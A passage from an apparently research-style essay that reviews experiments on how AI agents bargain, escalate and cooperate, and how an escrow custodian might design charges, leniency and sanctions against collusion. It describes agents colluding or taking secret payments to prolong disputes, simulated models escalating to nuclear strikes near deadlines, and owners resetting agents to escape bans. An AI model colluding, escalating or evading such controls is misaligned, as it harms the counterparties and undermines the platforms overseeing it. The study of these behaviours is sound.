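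### Detecting collusion among agents

Rules against human cartels offer another defence. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) group them into five categories and suggest an equivalent for AI agents in each.

| Measure | Among people | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans, prison | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion |
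| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess | Immunity for the first agent to hand over its logs |
| Monitoring and auditing | Screening of bids and prices | Logs of messages and actions, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, easier entry | Limited messages, changing partners, varied models |
| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Outside audits, staged release, human shutdown |

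Leniency for a party that reports a deal looks the most promising against secret payments, since only the parties may know about them. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A custodian could reward A for reporting a bribe. If the competitor offers A 60 to refuse arbitration and A can collect 80 by reporting the offer, the competitor has little reason to trust A. But the custodian can pay that reward from a fine only if the competitor has a deposit on the platform. The reward must also be smaller than the fine, or an owner with two accounts could stage a bribe and report itself. Idowu and colleagues warn of a similar trick in which agents take turns to collude and confess.

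The evidence for sanctions comes from simulated markets. Idowu and colleagues describe a study by Chica and others in which learning programs set prices and paid a penalty whenever their price was above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. That penalty depends only on prices, which are easy to observe. A similar penalty for refusing to settle would also punish honest claimants, because an agent paid to refuse looks much like one that refuses because it thinks it will win.

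Sanctions and leniency depend on agents having lasting identities. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy, reset or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost. If a platform bans "Model A", the developer can change 1 per cent of its parameters and return with "Model A.1" and a clean record. There is no accepted rule for when a modified agent counts as a new one.

A custodian can avoid much of that question by attaching penalties to the owner and the deposit instead of the model. This conflicts with another listed measure, giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form lasting partnerships. The custodian could do both by keeping a private record of who owns each agent and showing other agents only the pseudonym.

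Banned owners can also return by registering another company, so a ban only deters schemes that earn less than a new identity costs. If a new company and the business lost while it builds up a record cost 500 in total, a ban won't stop a scheme that earns 600, and the custodian has to require a deposit to cover the remaining 100.

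## Do current AI agents behave as these designs assume?

The rules in the earlier sections rely on incentives, so they assume that an agent keeps a dispute open only while doing so is profitable, and that it notices when a rule changes what is profitable. An agent that held out from habit would pay a delay charge and keep the dispute open. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents behave as the rules assume, mostly in games that only partly resemble the escrow dispute.

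### Slow bargaining and hasty agreements

The closest measurement of delay comes from simulated supply contracts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with each other 9,840 times. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. In most of the negotiations, each round of delay reduced the value of the deal. Rational players would have agreed after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds, and the delay cost them 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains.

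The most capable models took longer than the weakest ones (3.25 rounds compared with 2.75), but they also found better contracts, so the delay doesn't look like holding out for advantage. Leaving aside the cost of delay, they captured 98.9 per cent of the possible gains, while the weakest captured 91.0 per cent. Liang and Xu suggest that the stronger models turned down early proposals to search for better ones. A custodian that charged for delay from the first round would penalise that search, so it may make sense not to charge for the first few rounds.

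The weaker models had the opposite problem, accepting contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and none for the strongest. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies comparing language models with people and found a similar tendency in bargaining games, where models make more equal offers than people do and reject fewer unfair ones. An AI agent in B's position may therefore be more willing than a person to accept 16 out of 100. Accepting ends the dispute sooner, but it also rewards a rival for making poor offers.

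In Liang and Xu's experiment, the level of patience set in each model's instructions accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. This fits Rubinstein's result that the side that loses less by waiting gets more. The finding is awkward for a designer because an owner can write any level of patience into the instructions, whatever waiting really costs. If the custodian charges A's owner 2 per hour, the owner can still tell A to bargain as if waiting were free. Liang and Xu found that owners could gain by choosing the level of patience well.

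### Throwing good money after bad

In the war of attrition, an agent at hour 80 should ignore the 80 it has already spent. People often find this hard. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on an investment task that psychologists use to study this difficulty. The model played an executive who had put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, it had another $20 million to divide between them.

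People tend to put more money into a failing division if they chose it themselves. On its own, the model behaved much as the theory assumes, giving the failing division an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the original choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

Pairs of agents did not behave as these designs assume. When two agents discussed as equals whether to keep backing a failing investment, they kept backing it in 99.2 per cent of trials. When one agent decided and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2 per cent. An owner who uses several agents to run a dispute might do well to put one of them in charge.

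Barkett and colleagues also cast the model as an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model put 69 per cent of a $50 million budget into that division. They count this as irrational commitment, but the stock options gave the executive a financial reason to support the division. The model may just have been serving the interests it had been given, as an agent would if its vendor billed by the hour.

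The study used only one model and tested it on an investment, where there is no rival who might give up first. The results suggest that past spending alone won't keep a single agent in a dispute, but the study didn't measure how long an agent would try to outlast another.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

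Nine of the 21 games had no announced deadline and could last up to 40 turns. In the other 12, the models knew the deadline.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2's median peak of escalation | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

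GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost when there was no deadline, but became far more aggressive when there was one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a wide nuclear campaign on the last turn. The simulation includes random accidents, and one of them turned the campaign into all-out war. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline.

Payne's games with deadlines were shorter, partly because they could not run past the deadline, but one of the three models also played much more aggressively in them. A side that is about to lose when time runs out has little to lose by gambling. An escrow custodian would create the same temptation if it awarded the money to whichever side was ahead at the deadline. Splitting the money evenly should reduce that temptation, but Payne's games didn't include an even split.

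The models also never conceded in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which they chose 6.9 per cent of the time. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Two agents like these would continue the contest until something outside it stopped them, rather than follow the equilibrium in which each side concedes at a steady rate or the one in which B quits as soon as A looks stubborn.

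These results give little reason to expect the same from purchasing agents. The models were playing national leaders in a crisis, and every game ended with a winner, so a concession may have looked like a step towards defeat. It also isn't clear that a settlement better for both sides was available, so refusing to concede may not count as prolonging the conflict. The sample is small, too. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour could partly reflect the stories rather than the time limits.

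### More players, a known end and a chance to talk

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, changed such conditions one at a time in a simpler game. In each period, each agent chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a rival that did nothing, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 80 games under each condition.

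| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that knew the game had ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that could send each other messages | 42.5% |

The figure for three agents doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more aggressive. If each agent attacked independently at the rate implied by the two-player games, adding a third potential attacker would by itself raise the share to 79 per cent.

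A known end has a much larger effect, which agrees with Payne's results. In the last period, an agent has no future peace to protect, so it attacks. Its rival expects this and attacks one period earlier, and so on back to the start. The models' behavior only partly matched this argument, since the average game had 1.7 peaceful periods before the first attack.

A custodian could keep the agents from knowing when the dispute will end by stopping it at random and splitting the escrow. But calculated by the same method as before, this shortens the average dispute only if the chance of stopping is above 2 per cent per hour. Below that, each agent concedes more slowly because it might get a share of the split, and the average stays at 50 hours.

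Messages reduced attacks even though nothing bound the agents to keep their word. That supports the advice to let disputants keep talking during a pause. But because the game ends with the first attack, it can show only whether a conflict starts, not whether the agents would prolong it.

### People against machines in a live auction

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, studied 1,395 people in a live version of the dollar auction, where players can keep escalating. Two players bid for 100 points in steps of 5, and only the one who was behind could stop. Each pair played 30 rounds. Both players were people in 362 pairs, and one was an AI agent in the other 671.

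The agents were neural networks, but not language models, and had learned from about 104,000 actions by 206 human pairs. One type copied typical human play, while the other gave more weight to decisions that had worked out well.

Facing an agent lowered the median price by about 9 points. But both players finished the 30 rounds ahead in only 5.1 per cent of pairs with an agent, against 14.9 per cent of human pairs. Some pairs of people had settled into a truce, taking turns to win at a low price. A pair keeps 85 of the 100 points if the winner bids 10 and the loser 5, but only 5 points if they bid 50 and 45.

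Pairs with an agent seldom found such a truce. Ferraz and Houf point out that both players had finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 pairs the agents learned from, so the agents had few examples to copy. They also say the result applies to these agents and not to machines in general, since other researchers have built agents that cooperate well. Still, a company that trains an agent on records of human disputes could easily have the same problem. A custodian that looked only at the size of the bids would have missed the problem, because the bids went down.

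The median price also depended on what the researchers told people about their opponent. Telling them it was or might be human raised the price by 6.7 points, whoever they actually faced. Telling them it might be a machine trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points, and the plain label "an AI" had no detectable effect. The labels seem to have changed how often people raised their own bid when they were already winning. A platform that lets owners step into a dispute should therefore test how its description of the other side affects their behavior.

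### Do agents notice when the rules change?

These designs assume that agents adjust their behaviour to the rules. Sealed-bid auctions are a simple way to test this. An agent should bid less than the item is worth to it if the winner pays its own bid, and exactly what the item is worth if the winner pays the second-highest bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) finds that GPT-4o bid 82 to 88 per cent of the item's value under both of these rules and under a third, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In about two-thirds of its written plans, it said it would bid below the item's value, whether or not that made sense under the rule.

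GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, bid almost exactly as theory predicts when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. Three large non-reasoning models made more mistakes.

But models still differ. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two models, under rules that made honest bidding the best strategy. One model bid its true value every time, while the other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. The item still went to the right bidder in every auction, so the errors did little harm. Similar errors might do more harm if a custodian relied on honest reports to divide money.

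The same study tested bargaining, and every negotiation succeeded when offers had a fixed format. In free conversation, about 97 per cent succeeded with one model and 93 per cent with the other, which amounts to one or two failures in 30 negotiations. Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a three-way division of goods, but it succeeded in only 4.2 per cent of trials, and they treat the test itself as a failure.

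### CoopEval

The broadest test of mechanisms so far is *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark comparing six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In all four of its games, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

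The researchers then added mechanisms to the same games. With repetition, the same players met again and remembered recent rounds. With reputation, each player met new partners and could look at their records. With mediation, players could let a third party move for them, as in the delegation scheme described earlier. With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions.

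A contract can make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player that betrays a cooperative partner gets 3 and leaves it with nothing. They now agree that whoever refuses to cooperate pays the other 2. Betraying a cooperative partner then yields 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a player that refuses yields 2 instead of nothing, which is more than the 1 from refusing too.

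The table gives the average scores. Zero is the result if nobody cooperates, and one is the result if everybody does.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
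| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models almost always acted selfishly. When they cooperated under the mechanisms, most of the reasons they gave were selfish too. A designer would want this, because the rules are supposed to work on agents that care only about their own results.

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation if repeated games are likely enough to continue. The large differences between the scores must therefore come from how well the models used them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediation are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, while a record of past games leaves the agent to work out what its partner will do next. That is a reason for an escrow platform to charge 2 per hour, and to show the agent this charge before it acts, rather than warn it that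 stubbornness will damage its standing.

The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. This would undermine a reputation system, because even an agent with a good record would gain by discarding its identity if it could.

The gains behind these averages were also uneven. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. Claude still did much better than the 0.111 it scored without a mechanism, so it would have had reason to take part. But when some agents negotiate better than others, a rule that ends their disputes may produce settlements that favor the better negotiators.

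### What selection does and doesn't test

The last column of the table comes from a simulation. All six models started out equally common, and those that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps, as might happen if owners switched to whichever agent made them more money. Without a mechanism, the little cooperation there was disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, this process eliminated the models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal.

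This is encouraging, because one would expect competition to reward agents that exploit the rest. But the simulation selects only among the six original models, so it can't introduce a new agent built to defeat the rule. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work. They also note that every mechanism still allows an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates.

The way the models set up the mechanisms may also have helped. Each player proposed a contract or a mediator, and the players voted on which to use, so one good proposal was often enough for everyone. An escrow platform would normally write the rule itself. If it left the choice to a vote, the competitor in the escrow example would want a vote too. Tewolde calls the ranking a starting point and says other versions of the same mechanisms could do better or worse.

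### Charges, pauses and coalitions

None of these experiments isolates whether agents deliberately prolong conflicts for gain. An experiment that did would have to make a good settlement available while letting one agent earn more by refusing it. Teo found no published study that compares language models with people in all-pay auctions, the family of games that includes the war of attrition, and the results from Ferraz and Houf's agents don't fill that gap.

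None of them tests a delay charge either. Liang and Xu came closest when they removed the cost of delay from some negotiations, which made the talks longer. That is the effect the designs assume, but Liang and Xu think the wording may have cued the models to hurry without the models weighing the cost itself. Because the cost only reduced the value of the deal, the experiment also can't show whether it matters who receives the money.

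Changing an agent's instructions is the nearest thing to a cooling-off rule. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on war games between simulated nations, finds that two changes each reduced violent escalation by more than 80 per cent without any waiting. One was a prompt asking the models to reflect, with the aim of de-escalation. The other was a lower "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If these results carry over to commercial disputes, a custodian could get much of the benefit of a pause by asking each agent to review its decision, which takes seconds. But an owner who profits from the dispute can write instructions that encourage escalation.

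The largest gap in the evidence is how agents behave in coalitions. Tewolde lists deceptive opponents and collusion against third parties as ongoing work, so CoopEval's scores don't show what would happen if somebody paid an agent to refuse a contract. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that cooperation between some agents can harm others, as in collusion.

The escrow example could be run as an experiment in which two language models each pay 1 per round to maintain a claim to 100 points, with a standing offer to split the points equally. By the earlier calculations, charging each model 2 per round should cut the average dispute from 50 rounds to 17 if the charge goes to an outside fund, but not if the models pay it to each other. Dispute lengths vary widely, but 50 disputes under each rule should be enough to distinguish an average of 17 rounds from an average of 50. Teo argues that models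 may recall the published solutions to famous games instead of working out what to do, so the experimenters should avoid the textbook wording.

They could then let a third model secretly pay one of the two to stay in. With the charge in place, this should double the average length to about 33 rounds. An agent would be prolonging the dispute for gain if it accepted the even split when unpaid but refused it when paid.
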